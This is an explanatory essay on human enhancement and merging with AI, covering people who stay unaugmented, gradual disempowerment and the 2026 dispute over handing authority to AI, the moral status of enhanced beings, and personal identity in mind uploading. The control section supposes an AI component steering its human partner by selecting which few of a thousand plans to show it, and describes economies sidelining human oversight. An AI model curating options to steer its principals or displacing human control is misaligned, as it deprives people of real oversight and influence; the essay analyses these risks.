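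In a 2023 survey by Harvard Medical School, 82 percent of respondents were at least slightly interested in embryo screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30 percent would consider having IVF to get it. Because the 30 percent includes everyone who would consider IVF, it is a ceiling on uptake, and it is far below the 90 percent in the worked example. Cheap laboratory-grown eggs might raise that ceiling by sparing women the hormone injections and the procedure to collect their eggs. Ninety-two percent of respondents also had at least slight concerns that screening would create false expectations about the child.

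Opposition may also lead to laws against screening. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, where Brown works, opposes the practice and commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,100 people in 2025. Four in five had at least some concerns about how people might use the technology. The Federalist (2025) reports that most of Donald Trump's voters in the poll wanted to outlaw screening for projected intelligence, while 37 percent would ban it even for predicted medical traits. However, the Harvard results show that people can have concerns about the technology and still use it.

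### People who never adopt

Anders Sandberg, who helped write the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, expects unaugmented people to last a very long time. He argues in The Conversation that some would refuse enhancement on principle, even if it became as cheap and common as mobile phones, and would build their identity around being "normal" humans. Over many generations, the most enhanced people might become one or more new species, while those who refused might declare themselves the "real humans". He thinks this branching is more likely than one species replacing another everywhere.

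Sandberg compares the holdouts to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. The comparison supports his claim that a group can decline popular technology for generations without disappearing, but it also shows that such a group depends on the society around it. Sandberg thinks that if biological humans die out, and no more immediate disaster is to blame, the most likely reason is a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and their successors. The date of the last unaugmented person's death would then depend on how others treated the holdouts, however quickly people took up augmentation.

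A group of refusers also has to persuade its children to refuse. The Amish have large families, and most of their children stay. Suppose refusers start as 10 percent of a generation and have three children per couple, while everyone else has two. If all the children follow their parents, refusers become a majority after six generations, or about 150 years. If a third of the refusers' children leave in each generation, the group stays the same size and slowly shrinks as a share of the population.

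## Control, and the people who stay unaugmented

If some people stay unaugmented for generations, their safety will depend on who controls AI and on how augmented people treat them. Supporters of merging with AI believe it would keep humans in control. Even if they are right about the people who merge, the rest would share the world with beings far more capable than themselves.

### The one-team argument

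Altman called for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", to avoid a conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet. He thought that without a successful merge, humans might only be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

Strad, a recent graduate who writes about AI safety on a forum for effective altruists, has an intuition that an AI that was part of a person would share that person's motives, perhaps more reliably than if programmers had tried to put them in. This would be a reason to expect the team to keep working together. Strad also asks whether a link to a superintelligence would give the person full control of it.

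Belonging to one species has never stopped people from fighting over land and power, so safety would have to come from the members' care for one another. Altman recommends this care but doesn't explain what would produce it. His argument also holds only if merged beings keep human aims, their human part still influences what they do, merging comes in time, and most people can join.

### Whether human aims are safe

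Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but by the end of his 1993 paper he was sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He also argued that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, even though losers today can often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He wrote that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

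Vinge's doubts are a serious problem for the one-team argument because they apply even if merged beings keep human aims. Those aims include caring for children and helping strangers, but also revenge and the wish to rule. A would-be dictator today needs thousands of helpers, any of whom may refuse, but might need none after merging with a superintelligence.

Chalmers, by contrast, saw the human values of such minds as an advantage. He and Vinge could both be right, because an AI has no evolved aggression, but careless training could give it harmful aims that nobody intended or noticed.

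Some philosophers want to improve people's motives as well as their intelligence. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that cognitive enhancement raises acute problems because harming people is easier than benefiting them, and that people should therefore look for biological means of moral enhancement. Thomas Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement*, takes moral enhancement to mean giving people morally better motives. But whoever designed such a treatment would decide which motives were better, and so would have considerable power over everyone who took it.

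### Whether the human part would keep its influence

A merged being could have human desires and still act mostly on an AI's judgement. Suppose its artificial part considers a thousand plans and offers three to the biological part, which picks one without seeing the other 997. The biological part's influence depends on how well the artificial part understands what the biological part wants and how honestly it selects the three. Designers face the same problem with an AI outside the head, so merging doesn't remove it.

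Competition also gives people a reason to leave out the human part of a system, because waiting for it slows the system more as AI gets faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose business to companies that give AI more control. States that rely on humans for defence or administration would fall behind in the same way. A merged being that had to compete for work would be under similar pressure. It could consult its biological part less often without anyone needing to remove that part.

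Merging must also happen soon enough, and the available methods of enhancement are far behind AI. If AI overtakes people first, they will be able to merge only with the permission of the AI systems or whoever controls them. But an AI willing to share its power with much weaker people would probably be safe to live beside anyway, so merging would be a benefit of safe AI and could not be what made it safe.

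Torres predicts that the billionaires who control the technology would never let the masses join. That is a guess about motives, and companies usually want more customers. Torres's question about who would own the computers that run digital minds is harder to dismiss, because someone whose mind ran on rented hardware could go on thinking only if the owner kept it running.

Some people would refuse to merge even if it were free. If a tenth of the world's eight billion people refused, 800 million would remain outside the merged population. By Altman's reasoning, the two groups would be like two species, and they would probably come into conflict if both wanted to dominate. A supporter of merging could reply that the merged population would be strong enough to tolerate a weaker group. But if great strength makes tolerance likely, a separate AI might tolerate humans too, and the case for merging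 becomes much weaker.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any species seizing it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments broadly serve human interests today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human work, so the people who run them have to keep the population reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on human work.

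A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because the shopper earns money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. For over a century before Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60 percent of American output went to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income unless governments redistributed a great deal of money. Businesses would then have less reason to make what people want.

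Governments might change in a similar way. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position, and it could replace with AI the police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse its orders. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

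Redistributing AI's profits would help people buy what they need, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make them dependent on the state as the state needed them less. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

The comparison with oil states is the best evidence for this argument, though it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a political backlash might interrupt AI's progress while people still have enough power to change course.

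Enhancement could slow the process if enhanced people's work remained valuable. But governments and employers would then need enhanced people in particular, and unaugmented people would lose their bargaining power sooner.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over how much authority people should give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view use the example of self-driving cars, saying it is logical for people to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

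The report also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Other executives presented themselves as defenders of human control. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was less hopeful and, according to Mills, again compared humans in an age of superintelligence to "pet Labradors", although he has backed brain technology meant to preserve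 a human advantage.

Amodei responded that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro also reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

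Amodei's distinction works well for a single car or drug. It is less clear once AI drafts laws, assesses benefit claims and advises ministers, because governing consists largely of such tasks. Each office could automate its own work for sensible reasons, and people could still lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if everyone involved opposed handing control to AI.

Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing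 over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI lab who sees no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI and prefers that to everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks every plan for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

### Greater ability and higher moral status

Even if enhanced people kept control of AI, they might decide that unaugmented people mattered less. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right, and it limits what others may do to that being. Greater ability doesn't usually raise moral status. A brilliant surgeon, for example, has no stronger right to life than a patient.

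The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that all persons have the same moral status, according to Nicholas Agar, a critic who quotes the argument at length in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012). A person here is a being that can act on reasons and take part in holding others accountable. Above that threshold, reasoning better makes someone a more capable person but doesn't raise their moral status. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and few would give the best reasoners stronger basic rights.

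McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asks whether there might be a second, higher threshold of moral status. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Most people accept that killing one innocent person could be right if it were the only way to save enough others. If the number needed is 1,000, McMahan finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could be right to save only 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

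McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about simply having more of the same abilities. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged from improvements to simpler abilities in animals, and enhancement might similarly produce something new. For example, a supra-person might experience another person's mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view. McMahan thinks the view that humans are already above the only threshold is "too congenial to be true", though he says his speculations prove nothing.

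Agar goes further and argues that a moral status higher than that of persons probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sheep and cats have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning has no known upper limit, he doubts that moral status stops rising at the human level. He thinks unenhanced people can't describe the next status because anyone who understood the reasoning it requires would already be capable of it.

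Three levels of moral status are limited evidence for a fourth. If people below the new level can't understand what qualifies a being for it, they also can't tell whether a claim to it is true or merely self-serving. Agar thinks they should defer to sincere enhanced beings, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But enhanced beings, unlike mathematicians, could benefit from that deference by gaining permission to use other people's bodies.

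On Agar's view, this danger would remain even if enhanced beings behaved perfectly morally. Humans allow painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Enhanced beings with a higher status might similarly be justified in experimenting on unaugmented people, who would be useful subjects because they would be closely related to the enhanced. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities" and expects them to arise more often than emergencies. The victims would have no valid complaint against the experimenters, only against the people who had created beings of higher status.

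### Replies to McMahan and Agar

Ron Sandler argued in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) that unenhanced people would keep their moral status because their abilities and relationships would not change. A commenter objected that the unenhanced could still lose out when goods were scarce, since people would feed a chimpanzee before an oyster. Sandler accepted this but compared it to population growth, which reduces each person's fair share without lowering anyone's status. He added that it would be wrong to deliberately create a situation in which some had to be sacrificed for others.

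Sandler's comparison works for smaller shares of food or housing, but being a subject in a lethal experiment is a different kind of loss. A better answer to Agar is that people are protected from such experiments because they can reason, and they would still be able to reason after someone smarter came along. Agar rejects this answer because, in the cases we know, beings of higher status may use those of lower status. But his examples are carrots and monkeys, which, unlike unaugmented people, can't ask for a justification or understand that they have been refused one.

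Common beliefs about disability also count against tying protection to ability. McMahan notes that most people would allow doctors to kill a chimpanzee for its organs to save a human adult, but would never allow them to kill a human whose mental capacities were no higher than the chimpanzee's. If most people are right, humans can differ greatly in ability and still have the same protection against being sacrificed. This reply rests on a widely shared conviction that McMahan thinks nobody has yet satisfactorily justified.

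### What equal rights would cover

If enhanced people accepted Buchanan's view and the law gave everyone the same rights, unaugmented people would be safe from the worst treatment but could still lose much of their income and influence.

| Area | What equal rights would forbid | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Life and body | Killing people or experimenting on them for others' benefit | Others decide which diseases to study |
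| Work | Rejecting applicants just for being unaugmented | Employers hire whoever does the job better |
| Property | Seizing an unaugmented person's savings or home | Land and energy become too expensive |
| Politics | Taking away the vote | Voters can't judge what they are voting on |
| Courts | Denying someone a hearing | Nobody can understand the law without AI |

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas mentions that a more intelligent person might disadvantage the unenhanced by out-competing them for jobs or by discriminating against them for their lower intelligence. Laws can address discrimination fairly directly, but they can do little about honest competition, because an employer who chooses the better worker hasn't violated anyone's rights. People who owned shares or land could live without a job, so for many unaugmented people, ownership and public support would matter more than employment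 law.

The right to vote gives people less control if they can't follow the arguments. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might need AI to deal with parts of public life, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. A client can ask a second lawyer, but voters who can't follow any of the experts have to decide whom to trust, and the advisers may all have similar interests. Castro reports that Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If he is right and enhancement works only at birth, unaugmented people could remain the majority and win elections for decades, yet be unable to check the advice their governments follow.

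### Remedies

Making enhancement available to everyone is the most direct answer to the fear of a sinister elite. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, report that some supporters think enhancement may be morally required to make competition fairer, since people are born with unequal talents. Public funding could help people who want an enhancement and can't afford it. It wouldn't help those who refuse, who would find it harder to compete as more people accepted. It also wouldn't guarantee anyone a job if AI outperformed enhanced people too.

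A right to refuse would stop governments and employers from forcing enhancement on people, but it wouldn't make refusal practical. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who avoid AI will lose more and more contact with others as it becomes part of culture and social life. Refusing implants could have the same effect. To be useful, the right would have to come with an income, and with schools and public offices that unaugmented people could use. Enhanced people or AI companies would probably pay for most of this. Vinge hoped for "benign treatment" of those who stayed unaltered, and suggested that they might even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves, but only seeming to be masters would give them no way to insist on good treatment.

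Agar would instead limit enhancement itself. He compares the danger to climate change, where the harm is uncertain but bad enough to justify restraint. His limit would apply to enhancements strong enough to risk creating beings of higher status, so a gain of a few IQ points from embryo selection would probably be acceptable.

A stricter law that allowed treatment and banned enhancement would need a line between repair and improvement, and McKibben saw no obvious one. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, a survey of the debate, gives examples, expressed here in IQ points. Curing a disease that lowered someone's IQ from 130 to 115 is treatment, even though the patient was still above average, while raising a healthy person's IQ from 70 to 85 is enhancement, even though that person remains well below average. A cap on the final level of ability would avoid this problem, but it would still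 face Vinge's objection that a ban merely lets someone else get the technology first. If the cap applied only to humans, AI would also pull further ahead of them.

Reserving certain decisions for humans has the advantage of also limiting AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. International agreement would reduce both pressures, but governments would have to reach it while competing with one another.

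They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed, and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be understandable to humans. This requirement could help unaugmented people a great deal, provided regulators tested the explanations on them and not on enhanced officials.

A law that reserved authority for humans would also have to specify whether a merged being counts as human. If it does, enhanced people could hold every reserved office, with AI doing most of the thinking behind their decisions. If it doesn't, the law would bar people from office because of a change to their brains, and they could reasonably call that discrimination. A legislature could avoid both results by reserving some seats for unaugmented members, who would still need advisers they could trust.

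## Whether the same person survives the change

People who hope to merge with AI or upload their minds usually expect to enjoy the results themselves. If the being that woke up afterwards were somebody else, the original person would be dead. Checking that being's memories and behaviour can't show whether the person survived, because a perfect copy would pass the same tests.

Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike from being one and the same thing, which they call numerical identity. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Survival therefore requires more than the right organisation, and theories of personal identity disagree about what else it requires.

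### Four theories

On a biological theory, a person survives as long as a particular living organism or brain does. This fits the fact that people are animals.

Psychological theories hold that a person survives only if their memories, intentions and character continue through the right kind of causes. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes narrow and wide versions. The narrow version requires the same brain, or hardware that has grown out of it, to sustain the person's mental life. The wide version allows any cause, including a scanner. Psychological theories are attractive because of imagined cases in which surgeons remove the whole body except a working brain. The person's thoughts would continue, so it is hard to deny that the person would too.

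Closest-continuer theorists hold that people survive as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. On a further-fact theory, identity is something beyond body and psychology, perhaps a soul, and does not come in degrees.

The table applies these theories to a modest implant, gradual replacement of the brain, and a scanned copy. It assumes that an artificial brain can be conscious.

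| Theory | Implant | Gradual replacement | Copy, original destroyed | Copy, original alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Survives | Survives if the organism matters, dies if the living brain does | Dies | Survives as the original |
| Psychological, narrow | Survives | Probably survives | Dies | Survives as the original |
| Psychological, wide | Survives | Survives | Survives | Both qualify, though one person can't be two |
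| Closest-continuer | Survives | Survives | Survives as the copy | Survives as the original |
| Further-fact | Probably survives | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Larger implants are harder to judge. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, describes a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half the brain with silicon. Most patients would feel that either they or someone else would wake up afterwards. On a psychological theory, there may be no fact about which, because the answer depends on how much continuity people choose to require. Similarly, historians can know everything that changed in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 and still have to decide whether to call it the same nation.

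### What the scenarios assume

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information or organisation and survives wherever the pattern continues. He wrote, "I am principally a pattern that persists in time", and hoped that people without biological bodies could back themselves up. A backup protects people from death only if restoring it brings them back, so Kurzweil needs something like the wide psychological theory. Moravec needs it too, because he wanted to move minds into machines. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement by the organisation Humanity+, calls a similar view widely accepted and adds that earlier stages of a person must help cause later ones.

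Patternism, the view that a person is a pattern, easily explains how someone could survive being copied, but it has more trouble explaining how they could survive growth. If a person is one exact pattern, any change ends them, even the changes that happen during a night's sleep. Kurzweil must therefore mean a pattern that can change a great deal, as long as it changes gradually. For anyone who wants a millionfold gain in intelligence, the important question is then how much the pattern can change and still be the same person.

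Hanson's economy depends on emulated workers accepting that a copy they make of themselves for an afternoon's work will end at five o'clock. Other members of the copy's clan, who are all copies of the same person, may regard this as forgetting an afternoon. The copy that is about to end might see it as death, unless it cares only that the clan's memories and projects continue somewhere.

The implants that Musk and Altman have backed leave the brain in place, so at first a person could use them and remain the same person under any of the theories. But Kurzweil expects the biological part of a merged mind to become "of increasingly little consequence". When that part died, the machine part might carry on alone. A biological theorist would say that the person had died. A defender of the narrow psychological theory would have to decide whether the machine had already become part of the hardware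 of the person's mind. Embryo selection avoids the problem because no one exists beforehand who would have to survive it.

### Whether consciousness would fade

Chalmers first asks whether an upload would be conscious. He assumes that a silicon circuit can respond to every input just as a neuron does, which would be false if neurons did something no computer can calculate. He then imagines technicians replacing a person's neurons with such circuits one at a time, while the person behaves exactly as before. The person's consciousness could disappear suddenly, fade out, or stay.

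Suppose consciousness disappeared suddenly when technicians replaced one component. They could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces instead. Either consciousness would then fade over several pieces, or replacing a single piece, perhaps smaller than a neuron, would end it. Chalmers thinks the second possibility is extremely unlikely.

If consciousness faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white while praising the colours of a sunset and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. They would reason as well as ever, yet be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay throughout.

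Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He therefore thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, and unlike simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet.

Chalmers's argument challenges anyone who thinks that neurons have a special power to produce experience, because they must say when experience would disappear. But the person's reports would be the same in all three cases, since the circuits reproduce whatever the neurons did to produce speech, so no test could tell the cases apart. The conclusion therefore depends on how absurd it is for a mind to be so wrong about itself, and someone firmly committed to the biological view can accept that absurdity. Chalmers also predicts that few people will doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives who are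 partly uploaded. This prediction is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if he were wrong about consciousness.

### The copy beside the original

A conscious upload could still be a new person. Chalmers imagines that technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the result on a computer. He calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the upload DigiDave, and sets out an argument for pessimism:

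1. If the original is still alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original is alive, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

Most people would leave Dave's house, friends and bank account with BioDave, which fits the first premise. Carboncopies, an organisation that the neuroscientist Randal Koene founded, objects that this treats the biological man's judgement as final and the upload's as a mistake. DigiDave would be just as sure that the procedure had worked and that he was Dave. The objection is fair, because BioDave's confidence doesn't prove who is Dave, but neither does DigiDave's. If both were identical to Dave, they would also have to be identical to each other, yet within an hour they would have had different experiences.

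Closest-continuer theorists reject the second premise. They hold that DigiDave is Dave if the original is gone, and a copy if the original still exists. Chalmers notes that many people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something so external. If a technician in another room forgot to destroy the original brain, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though nothing inside the computer would be different.

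Chalmers thinks the optimist's best option is to treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case in which a surgeon moves the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, and both halves go on working. The original person can't be identical to both patients, and neither has the better claim. Parfit concluded that the person is identical to neither, but that the person's relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Weir applies Parfit's argument to computers: if loading a mind onto one machine is as good as survival, loading it onto a second machine as well can't turn the result into death.

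This reply offers more comfort to Dave than to BioDave, because before the scan Dave can look forward to both futures. If BioDave wakes up, has lunch and then learns that the technicians still intend to destroy him, DigiDave's existence is much less of a comfort, since DigiDave won't remember the lunch and BioDave won't experience anything that happens to DigiDave. On the fission view, then, it matters a good deal whether a destructive scan finishes before the patient could wake up. The view also doesn't settle who would own Dave's house.

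### One percent a month

Chalmers's argument for optimism starts from a slower procedure, in which technicians replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dₙ is the person after n months, so D₀ is Dave before the first operation and D₁₀₀ has a wholly artificial brain.

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Dₙ₊₁ is the same person as Dₙ.
2. If every one of these steps preserves identity, D₁₀₀ is the same person as D₀.
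3. So D₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The first is plausible because 1 percent is so little. Someone who denies it has to find a step that kills Dave, and technicians could divide that step into smaller ones until the loss of a single neuron would be what killed him. People lose neurons all the time, so they might then be dying without anyone noticing.

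However, many arguments of this form fail. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves no sand. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, so that each Dₙ almost completely survives as the next one while Dave slowly dies. Chalmers answers that the brain replaces much of its ordinary matter over the years, and few people believe that this slowly kills them.

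Weir objects that he could survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike the bricks, Chalmers's circuits keep Dave thinking. Weir replies that this helps only if preserving the brain's functions also keeps Dave the same person, which is what Chalmers needs to prove. The Lego case does show that making each step small isn't enough. Chalmers needs a reason to think that function matters, and he finds one in consciousness.

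If Dave stays awake throughout, his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, forming a single stream through the whole process. Chalmers regards a single stream as very strong evidence that the same person was there all along. According to Weir, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that there could be experience at every moment without its belonging to the same person at the end as at the beginning. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers concedes that this isn't obviously inconceivable. If people have souls, the souls might swap in the middle of a stream. The objection is hard to refute but proves very little about uploading, because souls could swap just as easily in ordinary life.

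### Speeding up the process

Chalmers argues that if Dave can survive having his brain replaced gradually over 100 months, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive the same process in a day, an hour or a few seconds. In the limiting case, the whole brain is replaced at once. Dave might therefore survive instant destructive uploading, and so might survive as DigiDave after all.

He thinks the pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages are essential to the person's survival. In the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, carpenters replace the planks of a ship one by one over many years. Most people would say the ship survives, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. The old neurons work alongside the new ones at every stage of gradual replacement, but never do so in instant replacement.

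Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about both procedures. They argue that in destructive uploading, a person might go from Australia to the United States in a moment without crossing the space between, and that objects don't move like that. Chalmers replies that some objects do. A decree could move a university from one town to another instantly, and people move databases between computers every day. If people are made of matter, as universities are, Corabi and Schneider need to explain why only people have to travel continuously.

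They think gradual uploading has the same fault, because there will be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers says there is no such moment in the process he has in mind, in which a fully biological brain becomes 99 percent biological, then 98, and so on. A procedure that collected data gradually and started the upload at the end would have the moment they describe. Anyone choosing a clinic would need to know which procedure it used, because both could be called gradual.

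Their other argument is that technicians could gradually upload one person to two places at once, and the two uploads couldn't both be that person. Chalmers answers that a second set of circuits is only a backup if it doesn't affect the remaining brain. If both sets affect the brain, all three form one system, and separating them later would be another case of fission, which is a puzzle for everyone but isn't made worse by uploading.

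### Whether speed makes a difference

Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that people should judge the two procedures alike. They imagine that both produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and use instant replacement as an intermediate case to connect them.

Wiley and Koene first compare a scanned copy with instant replacement, which differ mainly in distance. A copy may start up in another building or another solar system, but even a circuit that replaces a neuron sits a tiny distance from where the neuron was. It would be odd if a person survived a move of 93 centimetres and died at 94. They then compare instant with gradual replacement, which differ in speed. At 1,000 neurons a second, the process takes about 1,000 days, and technicians could raise the rate a little at a time until it was instant.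 Again, no point on the scale seems to separate survival from death. They conclude that if distance and speed don't matter, either scanned copies and gradual replacement both preserve the person or neither does.

Weber accepts the first comparison for the sake of argument and attacks the second. A tree can replace all its cells over many years and remain the same tree, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced in an instant, the result would be a new tree. He suggests this is because a lasting object must cause its own later states. A statue is round today because it was round yesterday, while a perfect replica of a lost Michelangelo gets its shape from the person who made it.

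Newly fitted parts begin as outsiders and become part of the object by working with the rest. Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which each new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If r parts change in each unit of time, the share of old parts once the process is under way is:

old share = 1 − 3r/100

When one part is replaced per unit, 97 percent of the parts causing the object's next state are old. The figure falls to 85 percent at five parts per unit, 70 percent at ten, and zero if every part is replaced at once. Weber concludes that a person could survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

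This is a good answer to the claim that speed can't matter, but it makes survival depend on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure. If a silicon neuron became part of the brain after one second of normal work, technicians could replace a whole brain in ten hours with only about 0.003 percent of it new at any time. If it took a year, even Chalmers's 100-month schedule would leave 12 percent new. Weber admits that there may be borderline cases where it is indeterminate whether the person survived. Many people find this very hard to accept about themselves, even though they accept it about trees.

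### Only an abstract object could be uploaded

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that the whole comparison rests on a misuse of the word "uploading". As a child he wondered how a fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line and why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine sends instructions that a second machine uses to print another sheet. Uploading a file likewise transmits information and creates a copy at the other end.

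Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is like a novel. A novel is an abstract object that can exist in many copies, none of them the real one, so it can survive being scanned and having the original destroyed. A painting is a particular physical thing, and a museum that scanned one and burned the canvas would have lost the painting, however good the scan. If minds are like novels, a person could have many instances, just as a book has many copies, and BioDave and DigiDave could both be instances of Dave. Most theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, treat minds as particular things and so can't allow this.

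He adds that gradual replacement isn't uploading. Slowly replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper may preserve the sheet, but it doesn't send a copy anywhere, as a fax does. If so, Dave's survival of gradual replacement doesn't support the claim that he could survive a scan. Weber calls the dispute over the word "uploading" verbal, and it is for a patient who wants gradual replacement. The point still counts against Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading, because preserving one object may have little in common with sending information to another.

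Goldwater doesn't claim that minds are abstract, and there is a reason to doubt that they are. Two copies of a novel always contain the same story, but BioDave and DigiDave would begin to differ at once. In ten years, one might be married and the other bankrupt.

### Replacement and enhancement

All these arguments concern replacement, which changes the brain's material but keeps the mind's workings, while enhancement changes the workings themselves. A perfect artificial copy of Dave's brain would leave him just as forgetful and bad at algebra, but people who want to keep up with AI want their minds to work differently.

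Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory, an intention or a trait they have kept. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers his first battle as a young officer. When he was an officer, he remembered a beating he got as a boy, but he has since forgotten it. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, even if few direct links remain between him and the boy.

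Suppose an enhancement takes 100 steps, and each step breaks 1 percent of the remaining direct links to the original person. New memories and abilities form, but they don't add direct links to that person. After n steps, the share of the original links that remains is 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps | Links to the original that remain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

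Each stage keeps 99 percent of the previous stage's psychological links to the original person, so only about 37 percent remain after 100 stages. Even so, continuity never breaks if the rest of the mind changes as slowly. Perfect replacement preserves every psychological link, although none of the original brain remains.

Ordinary life breaks links too. If an adult lost 1 percent of the remaining links each year, 37 percent would be left after a century. An enhancement programme that broke 1 percent each month would produce the same change in eight years and four months. These rates are invented, and nobody knows how to count the links in a real mind, but the example shows why the small size of each step is not very reassuring.

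Someone who thinks survival requires only continuity will say that the person is still there after 500 steps. Chalmers leans this way. He thinks it reasonable to hold that he would survive a complete overhaul of his mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. Parfit thought that connectedness and continuity matter, rather than whether the later being is the same person, and connectedness comes in degrees. On his view, people have some reason to care about the being at step 100 and less reason to care about the one at step 500, even if both would ordinarily be called by the same name.

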